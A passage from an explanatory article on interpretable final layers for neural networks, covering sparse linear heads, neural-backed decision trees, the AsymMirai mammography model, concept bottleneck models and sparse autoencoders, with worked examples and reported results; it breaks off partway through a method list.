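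| Task | Full layer | Full layer, top features only | Sparse layer | Sparse layer, top features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.0 | 58.5 | 72.2 | 69.8 |
| ImageNet, robust network | 61.2 | 29.0 | 60.0 | 45.8 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 91.5 | 53.1 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Toxic comments | 83.3 | 55.4 | 82.5 | 82.3 |
| Obscene comments | 80.4 | 50.0 | 77.3 | 72.4 |
| Insults | 72.7 | 50.0 | 77.1 | 75.8 |

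Guessing scores 50% on the text tasks, so a summary that gives the five features with the largest weights as an ordinary text classifier's main reasons may describe almost none of its behaviour. Summarising a sparse layer this way is usually much safer, but for severely toxic comments the sparse layer's top five features also scored 50%.

### One class score, feature by feature

Wong and colleagues examined the features that a sparse layer used for the ImageNet class "quill". One seemed to respond to feather-like textures and another to a glass bottle in the background. In the invented example below, the photograph shows a fountain pen beside a glass ink bottle, and the quill score uses five features. As with the crow, each contribution is the feature's value multiplied by its weight.

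| Feature, as a person might name it | Value | Weight for "quill" | Contribution to "quill" | Contribution to "fountain pen" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feather-like texture | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Glass bottle | 2.5 | 0.7 | 1.75 | 0 |
| Thin pointed shape | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| Paper | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Shiny metal | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.30 | 0.45 |
| Total | | | 2.78 | 1.95 |

The model wrongly predicts "quill". To find out why, a reader can subtract each feature's contribution to the correct class from its contribution to "quill". The difference is largest for the glass bottle feature, at 1.75. Setting that feature to zero lowers the quill total to 1.03, and the model then predicts "fountain pen".

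Wong and colleagues ran this calculation on the real mistakes of a robust ResNet-50 with a sparse last layer. Zeroing a single feature corrected 5,673 of them. They report this as 26% of all the model's mistakes in their appendix, but as over 30% in their main text.

The names in the table's first column are guesses. Wong and colleagues make such guesses using feature visualisation and LIME. Feature visualisation adjusts an artificial image until the feature responds as strongly as possible. LIME usually explains a network's final prediction, but here it marks the parts of an image, or the words in a sentence, that raise a feature's value. For text, Wong and colleagues average each word's effect over many sentences and show the 30 words with the strongest effects in a word cloud.

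### Can people use the shorter list?

To test whether people could predict the model's behaviour, Wong and colleagues showed Mechanical Turk workers the visualisations and weights of five features that the model used for an unnamed class. The workers then chose which of three photographs best matched the features. The correct choice was the photograph to which the model gave the highest probability for that class. Workers were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the full one, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. With the sparse layer, they were right 57.3% of the time even when the correct photograph belonged to a different class, so they weren't simply guessing the class and picking a picture of it.

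This experiment used the robust network because visualisations of ordinary networks are often unclear. With sparse layers, the robust network was 57.7% accurate, using about 39 features per class, and the ordinary network was 72.2% accurate. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a shorter list helps, but weaker evidence that people can read the features of the more accurate network.

The debugging tests show more directly how the list is useful. Toxic-BERT, a classifier of online comments, had learned to treat mentions of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity, and its developers trained a second version to remove this bias. In the second version's sparse layer, identity words no longer appeared as evidence of toxicity, but they made up 43% of the word clouds for features that counted as evidence against it. Wong and colleagues then added the word "christianity"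 to toxic comments that the model had classified correctly. The sparse version classified 74.4% of the altered comments as non-toxic.

The original classifier, with its full last layer, made the same mistake on 62.2% of these comments, so the sparse layer helped find a fault in the network that people were already using. The size of the fault is less certain, because in the three examples the paper prints, the added word only tips comments that were already close to the 0.5 threshold. Their toxicity scores start at 0.51 or 0.52 and fall to between 0.45 and 0.49.

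The researchers also used the word clouds to choose edits that would change the model's predictions. In a sentence that the model had rated positive, they replaced a word that raised one of its features with a word that lowered the same feature. This reversed the prediction 73.1% of the time with the sparse layer and 52.2% with the full one. When they edited photographs by hand, adding a chain-link fence changed the prediction to "ballplayer", and adding water changed it to "snorkel".

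People could also often recognise the cause of a mistake. When workers saw a misclassified photograph and the main feature behind the wrong answer, they said the feature matched the photograph 70.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for a random feature.

### A decision tree as the last step

A decision tree can replace the linear layer. *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs* (2022) fits an ordinary decision tree to the activations of each layer in small image networks. The trees fitted to deeper layers nearly matched the network's test accuracy, but according to the paper, such a tree explains the network clearly only if it is concise.

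Harder tasks cause more trouble. When Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020), in *NBDT*, put an ordinary tree on the features of a ResNet-18, it lost about 11 percentage points on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Their own method, the neural-backed decision tree, takes the shape of the tree from the weights of the network's last layer:

1. Take the list of weights that the last layer uses for each class, and rescale all the lists to the same length. Each class becomes a leaf of the tree.
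2. Join the most similar classes or groups of classes in pairs, again and again, until a single tree contains them all.
3. Give each branching point the average of the weights of all the classes below it.
4. At each branching point, multiply the photograph's features by the weights of the two branches and turn the two sums into probabilities.
5. Multiply the probabilities along the path to each class, and predict the class with the largest product.

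The last step lets the tree recover from an early mistake. Suppose the first branching point gives "vehicle" a probability of 0.55 and "animal" 0.45. If the vehicle side is split evenly between plane and ship, each gets 0.275. If the animal side gives 0.9 to bird, bird gets 0.405 and becomes the prediction. A reader who follows the path to "bird" should therefore know that the model rated "vehicle" more likely at the first branching point.

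The network also has to be changed for the tree, so Wan and colleagues add the tree's errors to the training objective and retrain the network, or fine-tune it where they can't reproduce the original training. The table shows accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18, with and without the added objective.

| Dataset | Original network | Ordinary tree on its features | Neural-backed tree, no added objective | Neural-backed tree, with it |
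|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.0 | 94.0 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.9 | 64.5 | 61.9 | 77.1 |
| TinyImageNet | 64.1 | 52.1 | 45.5 | 64.2 |

On the full ImageNet, a tree built on a stronger network scored 76.6%, against 77.2% for the network alone. These good results come from training the features to suit the tree. When a tree was imposed on the existing features instead, accuracy fell by 14 and 19 points on the two harder datasets in the table.

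It is also less clear what the tree explains. Each question compares two weighted sums of all the features, so "animal or vehicle?" is someone's name for a calculation with hundreds of terms. Wan and colleagues take the names from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. They concede that it lacks words for some groups that networks form, such as fish and boats, grouped because both appear in water.

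Their surveys of users are weaker evidence than they first appear. In one, people had to say which of three images the model had misclassified. Random guessing would be right in about 200 of 600 responses. People were right in 237 of 600 when they saw all the tree's decisions except the last, and in 87 of 600 when they saw saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most. So the tree helped only a little, and the maps seem to have misled people.

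In another survey, people classified badly blurred images while they could see both models' answers. They agreed with the tree 52% of the time and with the ordinary network 28% of the time, although each model was right in 30% of cases. Wan and colleagues describe this as an improvement in trust. Since the tree was no more accurate, it is better to say that its explanations were more persuasive.

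### A medical case

Mirai is a network that uses mammograms to estimate a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years. Its developers trained it on images from 56,786 patients. Its image network computes features from four standard views, two of each breast. A second large network, a transformer, turns those features into five risk scores, one for each year.

In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) noticed that Mirai consistently predicted low risk when they replaced one breast's image with a mirror image of the other, even if the image contained a lesion that needed attention. This suggested that Mirai depends on differences between the two breasts. They kept Mirai's image network and replaced the transformer with a much simpler calculation. For each of the two viewing angles, AsymMirai compares the features of the left and right breast at many locations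 and finds the window, 1/25 of the view, where they differ most. The risk score is the average of these two differences. A doctor can see the differences as a heat map over the mammogram, with a box around the window used for the score.

They compared the models' AUCs on 41,988 screening examinations of 16,314 patients, although fewer patients had enough follow-up for the longer periods.

| Years ahead | AsymMirai | Mirai |
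|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

AsymMirai scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower than Mirai in every row, and all the differences were statistically significant. Part of the gap may arise because AsymMirai produces one score for all five periods, while Mirai makes a separate prediction for each. Donnelly and colleagues regard the one-year figures as debatable for both models, because the cancer may already be present.

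Donnelly and colleagues conclude that asymmetry was "a key to Mirai's reasoning", and the mirror test strongly supports this. However, the correlation between the two models' scores was about 0.7, so a straight-line relationship accounts for only about half of the variation in Mirai's scores. The researchers acknowledge that AsymMirai can't explain what Mirai did when the models disagree.

The box is still useful. In three false alarms that the paper illustrates, it led the researchers to an implant missing from one view, a badly positioned breast and harmless calcium deposits. Mirai also scored two of these patients as high risk, but its output did not show why. The paper reports a three-year AUC of 0.92 for 183 patients whose box stayed in nearly the same place from one examination to the next. These patients came from a group of 549, only five of whom developed cancer, so the figure is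 too uncertain to rely on yet.

### Newer heads that reshape the features

Recent methods use even fewer features and differ from earlier ones mostly in how they choose them. *QPM* (2025) uses about five features per class. Each feature is either assigned to a class or not, so there are no weights to compare. *QPM* chooses the features by solving one optimisation problem for all classes together. According to *DINO-QPM* (2026), the solution favours features that are associated with their class, differ from one another and respond to a small part of the image. The network then trains further with these assignments fixed, so its features adapt to the head.

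*CHiQPM* (2025) lets features count only in favour of a class and gives every class the same number of features. If two bird species share all their features but one, a reader can point to that feature as the difference between them. *DINO-QPM* applies the approach to DINO, a general-purpose image model of a kind engineers now commonly build on.

Like the neural-backed tree, *QPM* retrains the network to suit the readable part. That may make the features easier to understand, but the explanation applies to the retrained network, not the original. Finding faults in a system already in use, as Wong and colleagues did with the comment classifier, requires keeping its features unchanged.

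### The features remain opaque

One objection to all of these pipelines is that a readable last step explains only that step. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton describes a standard called decomposability, which requires every input, weight and calculation in a model to have an intuitive explanation. He points out that this rules out some models with heavily engineered or anonymous features, however simple their arithmetic. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by this standard, and by whether a person could work out the whole model's output by hand. Although a person can add up 20 weighted features by hand, nobody can work out those features from the pixels that way.

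Agarwal and colleagues attach the same condition to additive models. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) also warn against treating sparsity as interpretability. They ask whether anyone would call an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels. In their terms, a network with a sparse head is partially interpretable, since people can follow only some of its calculations. For images, they accept networks whose intermediate steps people can inspect visually. Rudin is also a senior author on *AsymMirai*.

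Lipton warns that the link between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age. In a refitted layer, a feature's weight likewise depends on which other features remain after the penalty is applied, so it shouldn't be read as the feature's fixed importance.

Defenders of the method can reply that engineers don't need to understand how a feature arises to test it. They can pick a feature from a short list, then change the input or switch the feature off and watch the result. The "christianity" test began with a guess from a word cloud, which could have proved wrong, and needed no theory of BERT's inner layers. This reply seems convincing to me for finding faults, which is all that Wong and colleagues claim to offer.

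It is much less convincing as a reason to trust a model in which nobody has found a fault. People name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most, but it also adds smaller amounts to many other predictions, where it may be responding to something else. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a representation as a few active units, are one attempt to separate these mixed responses. A name that fits the inspected photographs may also not fit images from a new camera or hospital.

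Wong and colleagues edited one image at a time, zeroing a feature they chose using the correct label. This diagnoses a mistake but doesn't repair the model, because removing the "glass bottle" feature for every image could spoil correct predictions of real quills.

Some faults lie in the features themselves, and inspecting the head will not reveal them. AsymMirai's three-year AUC was 0.73 for White patients and 0.63 for African American patients, and Mirai showed a similar gap (0.77 and 0.69). Donnelly and colleagues attribute the gap to the image network they took from Mirai, because only 3.75% of its training data came from African American patients.

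## How is the interpretable model fitted on concepts that people have named?

When a head uses a network's own features, people must guess what each feature means. Engineers can avoid this by naming the concepts first and giving the head one score per concept. Someone must then choose the concepts, and a person or another model must label examples of them. The methods differ mainly in who does these two jobs. All of them keep the network in the deployed system.

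### Two losses and three orders of training

Koh and colleagues turned an ordinary network into a CBM by giving one of its layers one unit per concept, then training each unit to match the labels for its concept. People supplied both the concepts and the labels. Besides the bird photographs, the researchers used 36,369 examples from a study of knee osteoarthritis, where the task was to grade the severity of the disease in an X-ray from 0 to 3. They used ten concepts that radiologists assess when assigning this grade, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space.

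Training uses two losses. The concept loss L_C measures how far the predicted scores are from the concept labels c, and the task loss L_Y measures how far the final prediction is from the right answer y. If g(x) = p(f(x)) stands for everything up to the concept scores, the three training orders are:

- **Independent:** fit g by minimising L_C(g(x), c), and fit the head separately by minimising L_Y(h(c), y). The head learns from the true labels but receives predicted scores once the system is in use.
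- **Sequential:** fit g in the same way, then fit the head on its predictions by minimising L_Y(h(g(x)), y).
- **Joint:** fit g and h together by minimising L_Y(h(g(x)), y) + λL_C(g(x), c). As λ approaches 0, this becomes ordinary training. As λ grows, it approaches the sequential order.

Of the three training orders, only independent and sequential training have two stages. But Koh and colleagues fine-tuned the network on the concept labels in all three, instead of freezing it.

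The training order affects how a reader should interpret the head. After independent training, the weight on "black wings" describes how the labelled attribute relates to each species. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) says that independent training keeps concepts closest to their human meaning but tends to be less accurate, because the head does not learn to handle mistaken scores. A sequential head does learn to handle them, so a small weight may mean either that the attribute is only weakly related to the species or that the network is bad at recognising it. For joint training, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports signs of the leakage described earlier.

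The table gives the errors on both tasks. For the X-rays, these are root mean squared errors, which measure the typical distance from the correct grade or concept value. The concept errors in the last row come from linear probes on the ordinary network.

| Training | X-ray grade | X-ray concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
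| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| No concept training | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

On the X-rays, using the concepts did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. On the birds, it reduced the two-stage models' accuracy by about 7 percentage points. The concept error there was 3.4%, which means that nearly four of the 112 attributes were wrong in an average photograph.

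Koh and colleagues offer a simplified analysis of when concepts should help. They assume that the concepts are a noisy linear function of d inputs and the answer is a noisy linear function of k concepts. For very large training sets, the avoidable error of the independent model, divided by that of a model without concepts, is then at most

((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where σ_Y² and σ_C² are the variances of the noise in the answer and in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 100 inputs and concept noise one tenth as large as answer noise, the bound is 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. If the two kinds of noise are equally large, it rises to 0.55. Concepts therefore help most when there are few of them and people can label them more reliably than the answer.

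Concepts can also make a model less dependent on backgrounds. In another test, Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, while the three CBMs misidentified between 48.2% and 49.6%. Several species share an attribute such as black wings, so the attribute appears against several backgrounds in training and the network is less likely to associate it with one. Koh and colleagues caution that a different set of concepts or a different change in the images might not bring the same benefit.

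### Correcting a concept

An intervention replaces a predicted concept score with a chosen value and runs the head again. Suppose, as an invented example, that a linear head grades a knee as

severity = 0.1 + 0.7 × narrowing + 0.5 × bone spurs

and that the network predicts 1.0 for narrowing and 2.0 for bone spurs. The grade is 0.1 + 0.7 + 1.0 = 1.8. A radiologist sees that the apparent spur is a flaw in the image and sets that score to 0. The grade falls to 0.8, and she can see that the spur accounted for the whole difference.

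Correcting a concept score changes only a number in the model. Koh and colleagues give the example of knee swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting the swelling score can improve the prediction, even though changing the swelling itself would not affect the arthritis. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) adds that a user can also intervene to give the model a hint, such as telling it in advance that a knee has bone spurs.

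Koh and colleagues simulated a helpful expert by replacing predicted scores with the true labels. Correcting two X-ray concepts reduced the error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model was the most accurate, as expected, since its head was trained on true labels. In a joint model with a very small λ, corrections slightly increased the error because its scores no longer matched the concepts closely.

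The X-ray head was a small three-layer network, so it was not readable in the sense used so far. A doctor could change a concept and see how the grade changed, but could not follow the arithmetic. When Koh and colleagues replaced it with a linear head, accuracy before any correction was similar, but correcting concepts helped less, for reasons they could not explain.

Correcting bird attributes takes more care because the head takes unbounded scores as input, while the labels are only yes or no. For sequential and joint models, the researchers set a score to its 95th percentile in the training data for "yes" and its 5th percentile for "no". They corrected related attributes together, so one answer about wing colour changed every wing-colour score, and they didn't correct attributes of body parts that the photograph didn't show. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after corrections to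 several groups of attributes. The researchers acknowledge that these results are optimistic because they assume an expert who never makes a mistake.

Engineers can avoid the percentile rule by rounding each score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the head. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes this as a way to keep extra information out of the scores, with some loss of accuracy.

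### Finding concepts with example images

Koh and colleagues needed concept labels for the training images, which few datasets have. Post-hoc CBMs need far less labelling because they keep the backbone frozen and only locate the concepts in its representation. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two sources of labels for this step: a separate collection of images that people have already labelled, and another model that labels the task's own images.

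Yuksekgonul and colleagues mainly use the first source. They represent each concept by a direction like those in the crow example, which researchers call a concept activation vector. The idea comes from TCAV, a 2018 method for explaining trained networks, and *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) describes the same procedure. The full pipeline is:

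1. Choose a list of concepts and collect images with and without each one. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used 50 pairs per concept.
2. Run the images through the frozen backbone and record their activations, usually at the layer before the output.
3. For each concept, separate the two groups with a linear support vector machine, which leaves as wide a margin as it can between them, and take the concept activation vector from the boundary.
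4. Score the task's training images along every vector, as with the crow.
5. Fit a sparse linear head on these scores and the task's own labels.
6. If the result is too inaccurate, freeze the head and add a second linear model r that reads all the backbone's features. The prediction becomes h(p(f(x))) + r(f(x)).

The example images can come from outside the task's dataset. For a network that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant, Yuksekgonul and colleagues took eight concepts, such as "blue-whitish veil", from a separate dataset that dermatology researchers had labelled. The head's weights were consistent with medical knowledge about which signs indicate cancer.

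Engineers can also skip the example images, but only if the backbone is CLIP's image network. CLIP pairs this network with a text network and places pictures and descriptions in a shared space, so the text network can turn the word "stripes" directly into a concept vector. For this version, the researchers drew concepts from ConceptNet, a public database of facts such as "a cat has whiskers". CLIP is less reliable for specialised concepts such as the veil.

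The table shows accuracy for CIFAR and the bird data, AUC for the two skin datasets, and mean average precision for COCO-Stuff, where the task is to recognise everyday objects.

| Task | Original model | Concepts from images | …with residual r | Concepts from text | …with residual r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 | 0.833 | 0.874 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 | 0.600 | 0.691 |
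| COCO-Stuff | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 | 0.755 | 0.769 |
| Birds (CUB) | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 | – | – |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 | – | – |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 | – | – |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that an interpretable model fitted on eight concepts matches the original model on both skin datasets. This is a fair description of the first dataset, but AUC fell by 0.085 on the second. They attribute the large gap on CIFAR-100 to their list of 170 general concepts being too coarse for its 100 classes.

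The residual recovers most of the lost accuracy, but it does so through a weighted sum of unnamed features, which people can't interpret. On CIFAR-100 with concepts from images, it recovered 16 of the 18 lost percentage points. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the residual mostly changed predictions that were wrong, though they acknowledge that it could dominate when the concepts are inadequate. The residual also weakens interventions. If a user corrects "black wings" in the concept scores, the residual may still respond to the network's original representation of the wings.

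### Asking other models for the concepts and the labels

With any of these methods, someone still has to find a suitable list of concepts. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, hand this job to a language model, GPT-3, and let CLIP score the images. Unlike the text version of the post-hoc CBM, their method works with any backbone:

1. Ask GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, the things people commonly see around it, and the broader categories it belongs to.
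2. Delete phrases longer than 30 characters, near-copies of a class name, near-duplicates of other concepts, and concepts that CLIP doesn't detect in the training images.
3. Have CLIP score each remaining concept on every training image.
4. Fit the concept projection so that its scores follow CLIP's, and drop the concepts for which the match is poor.
5. Fit a sparse linear head with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

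To measure the match in step 4, they take the projection's scores for one concept across all images, and CLIP's scores for the same images. They rescale both lists to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, cube every number, and compute the cosine of the angle between the lists. Cubing gives the most influence to the images that show the concept most clearly, because a score three standard deviations above average becomes 27, while a score one standard deviation above stays at 1.

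The researchers compared the result with the full backbone and with a sparse head fitted directly on the backbone's features, as Wong and colleagues had done. Places365 is a collection of scene photographs. Accuracies are percentages.

| Dataset | Concepts | Full backbone | Sparse head on features | Label-free CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 88.8 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 70.1 | 58.3 | 65.1 |
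| Birds (CUB) | 211 | 76.7 | 76.0 | 74.3 |
| Places365 | 2,202 | 48.6 | 38.5 | 43.7 |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 76.1 | 74.4 | 72.0 |

The label-free model was between 2.4 and 5.0 points less accurate than the backbone. On three datasets it beat the sparse head on raw features, even though the concept scores contain no information that the features lack. Each concept score is a weighted sum of all the features, so 30 concepts can draw on much more of the representation than 30 features can.

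The bird backbone scores 76.7% here and 61.2% in the paper by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, although both groups describe a ResNet-18 from the same public collection. Comparing the gap between each CBM and its own backbone is therefore safer than comparing accuracies across papers.

CLIP's scores are also a weak substitute for a person's labels. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, found that concept predictions in such models often didn't match the image, and that the lists included things no photograph can show, such as "loud music". They keep the language model's suggestions but use Grounding DINO, an object detector that searches an image for whatever a phrase describes:

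1. Ask a language model for visual features of each class.
2. For each training image, have the detector look for the features listed for that image's class, and keep the boxes it draws with enough confidence.
3. Drop any concept that the detector never finds. Label each remaining concept 1 if the image has a box for it and 0 if not.
4. Fit the concept projection on these labels, adding crops around single boxes as extra examples.
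5. Fit a sparse linear head on the task's labels.

The boxes let a person check where the detector found each concept. But the detector looks only for concepts on the list for the correct class. If "black wings" is listed for crows but not for a black-winged gull species, every photograph of that gull gets the label 0 for "black wings". *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the labels therefore leak information about the class.

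### Comparing models at the same number of concepts

A head that uses hundreds of concepts can be very accurate even when the concepts are poor, because together they let it recover most of what the backbone knows. Srivastava and colleagues therefore compare models by their number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight for each class:

NEC = (1/C) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1{Wᵢⱼ ≠ 0}

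Here C is the number of classes, Wᵢⱼ is the weight of concept j for class i, and 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If three species use 3, 5 and 7 concepts, the NEC is 5. To reach a target NEC, the researchers gradually weaken the sparsity penalty until the NEC is close to the target, then remove the smallest remaining weights.

They suggest an NEC of 5, so that a person can inspect every concept behind a decision. The table gives percentage accuracy at an NEC of 5. The last column repeats figures from Oikarinen and colleagues for the same types of backbone, so comparisons with it are only approximate.

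| Dataset | Label-free CBM, NEC 5 | VLG-CBM, NEC 5 | Full backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.1 | 88.6 | 88.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.5 | 65.7 | 70.1 |
| Birds (CUB) | 53.5 | 75.8 | 76.7 |
| ImageNet | 60.3 | 73.2 | 76.1 |

The limit greatly affects the label-free model, which scored 74.3% on the birds with about 30 concepts per species but 53.5% with five. VLG-CBM stayed within about one to four points of the backbone on the three harder datasets.

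Limiting the number of weights per class also makes short explanations more faithful to the model. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights per class in a label-free bird model without this limit, 49% of its predictions changed. For VLG-CBM, 0.12% changed, but this was nearly guaranteed because its head already had about five weights per class.

NEC counts concepts whether or not they are meaningful. On the bird dataset, a head limited to an NEC of 5 still scored 68.9% with random directions in place of concepts. NEC is also an average over classes, so it doesn't show how many concepts mattered in a particular decision. De Santis and colleagues propose measuring that with a related count, the number of contributing concepts.

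### Concept bottlenecks for text

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to text classification. They ask ChatGPT to list concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews. To score how closely each text matches each concept, they use a sentence embedding model to turn both into lists of numbers, then take the dot product of the two lists. This took about 1.6 hours on their largest datasets. Having a language model label every text would be too expensive, because one dataset, with 560,000 texts and 476 concepts, would take about 267 million queries. They then train the backbone and the concept layer to reproduce the similarity scores, and fit a sparse linear head.

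Before training, they also "correct" the scores by setting a concept's score to zero whenever ChatGPT listed the concept for a class other than the text's own. The table compares test accuracy, in per cent, with that of an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa, the same kind of language model they used as the backbone.

| Dataset | Without correction | With correction | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
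| Film reviews (SST2) | 90.1 | 94.1 | 94.6 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.1 | 98.1 | 97.8 |
| News topics (AG News) | 90.1 | 94.5 | 95.1 |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | 98.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 |

With the correction, the concept model is about as accurate as the ordinary one. But the correction uses the right answer to change the concept labels. If a negative review praises the food, its score for "amazing flavours" becomes zero, so the label no longer records whether the text mentions the concept. The uncorrected column is a better guide to how much accuracy the concepts provide by themselves, and its accuracies are 0.9 to 5.0 points below RoBERTa's.

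The model is still easy to edit. When Sun and colleagues removed "overpriced" from the Yelp model, 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79% of these reviews as complaining about prices, so the concept score mostly responded to what its name describes.

Generating text is harder, because no list of concepts covers everything needed to choose the next word. Sun and colleagues add unnamed units beside the concepts, but the head can then rely on these units instead of the concepts, as it can with the residual in a post-hoc CBM. To prevent this, they train a classifier to detect the concepts in the unnamed units, and train the units so that the classifier fails. They then tested whether turning up one concept made the model write about it, using only the datasets' own class labels as concepts, such as sport or business news. This worked in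 76% to 95% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 21% to 69% without the extra training. *Concept Layers* (2025) also criticises these models for being tied to one task and for depending on an outside language model to supply concepts.

### How large is the remaining gap?

Recent papers still report that concept models perform worse than their backbones. De Santis and colleagues write that the best CBMs "substantially underperform" the original network once researchers control for leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga also concludes that label-free models tend to perform worse, but made no new measurements and relied on tables published between 2022 and 2024, including those of Yuksekgonul and colleagues and Oikarinen and colleagues.

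Even when the gap in accuracy is small, the accuracy of a concept bottleneck model (CBM) doesn't show by itself that its concepts are good. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that post-hoc CBMs, label-free CBMs and VLG-CBMs on CIFAR-100 were about as accurate as heads fitted on the same number of random projections.

Part of the gap comes from poor labels. In *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Li and Huai (2026) try to reduce this problem by estimating how reliable each language model label is and accounting for that in training. Better labels won't help if the concept list leaves out something the task requires. Espinosa Zarlenga trained bird models with different numbers of attributes and found that a short list hurt independent models more than those that let extra information into the scores. De Santis and colleagues add that concepts chosen in advance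 may predict the answer poorly or be impossible to learn from the available data, and propose taking the concepts from the trained network instead.

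## Can the concepts come from the network itself?

A language model that proposes concepts has no information about what the backbone can detect. De Santis and colleagues found that the concepts proposed for a set of skin photographs included "warm to the touch" and "medical report", neither of which the images show. Concepts taken from the backbone avoid part of this problem because the backbone already represents them. They probably also help to predict the answer, since the backbone's training rewarded accuracy on the task.

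The network may also have learned concepts that people haven't discovered. De Santis and colleagues cite a team that extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. But engineers first have to find the concepts in the network's activations and work out what to call them.

### Why single neurons may not be enough

Single neurons, meaning individual numbers in a representation, are often hard to use as concepts because many respond to things that seem unrelated. InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. If a head gives one a large weight, a reader can't tell which of its meanings raised the score.

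*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) offers an explanation. A network can store more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to record three concepts. It can give them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. When only the second concept is present, the layer holds (−0.5, 0.87). Taking the dot product of this with each direction gives about −0.5, 1 and −0.5. Relu then changes the negative values to 0, which gives 0, 1 and 0, the correct values for the three concepts.

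When the first two concepts occur together, the same calculation gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both scores are half what they should be. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together. It also makes the individual numbers hard to interpret, because the first changes with all three concepts and the second with two of them.

A polysemantic neuron doesn't prove that a network uses superposition, though. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that concepts can have directions that are at right angles to one another but don't line up with the neurons. In that case, rotating the representation would separate the concepts without any extra units.

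### How a sparse autoencoder works

After rewriting a representation as a few active units, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to rebuild the original from them. If a is the list of activations, the SAE computes

s = relu(E(a − b) + c)

â = Ds + b

The list b is a baseline that the SAE subtracts at the start and adds back at the end. The table E turns what remains into one number per unit. The list c sets each unit's threshold, so a unit with a negative c stays at zero unless its input is strong enough. Each column of D is the direction that one unit adds to the rebuilt activations â.

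Training adjusts all four to minimise, on average over the training examples,

‖a − â‖² + λ Σⱼ |sⱼ|

The first term penalises differences between the original and the reconstruction, so the units have to preserve the information in the layer. The second term penalises activity, so the SAE uses few units for each input. For example, suppose a representation extends a distance t along one unit's direction, which has length 1, and no other unit is involved. The best value for the unit is t − λ/2, or zero if t is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the best value is 0.8 when t is 1.0, and zero when t is 0.1. The penalty removes weak activity, but also makes the SAE underestimate strong activity.

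Neither term refers to the meaning of a unit or to the answer the head has to predict. Researchers hope that a sparse description will also be understandable, and in some networks it often is. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) extracted a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer language model. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) found curve detectors in that network's early layers that researchers had missed when they examined neurons one at a time. The SAE also split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings.

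### From units to a concept bottleneck

De Santis and colleagues use an SAE to build a post-hoc CBM, which they call Mechanistic CBM:

1. Train an SAE on the backbone's activations for the training images.
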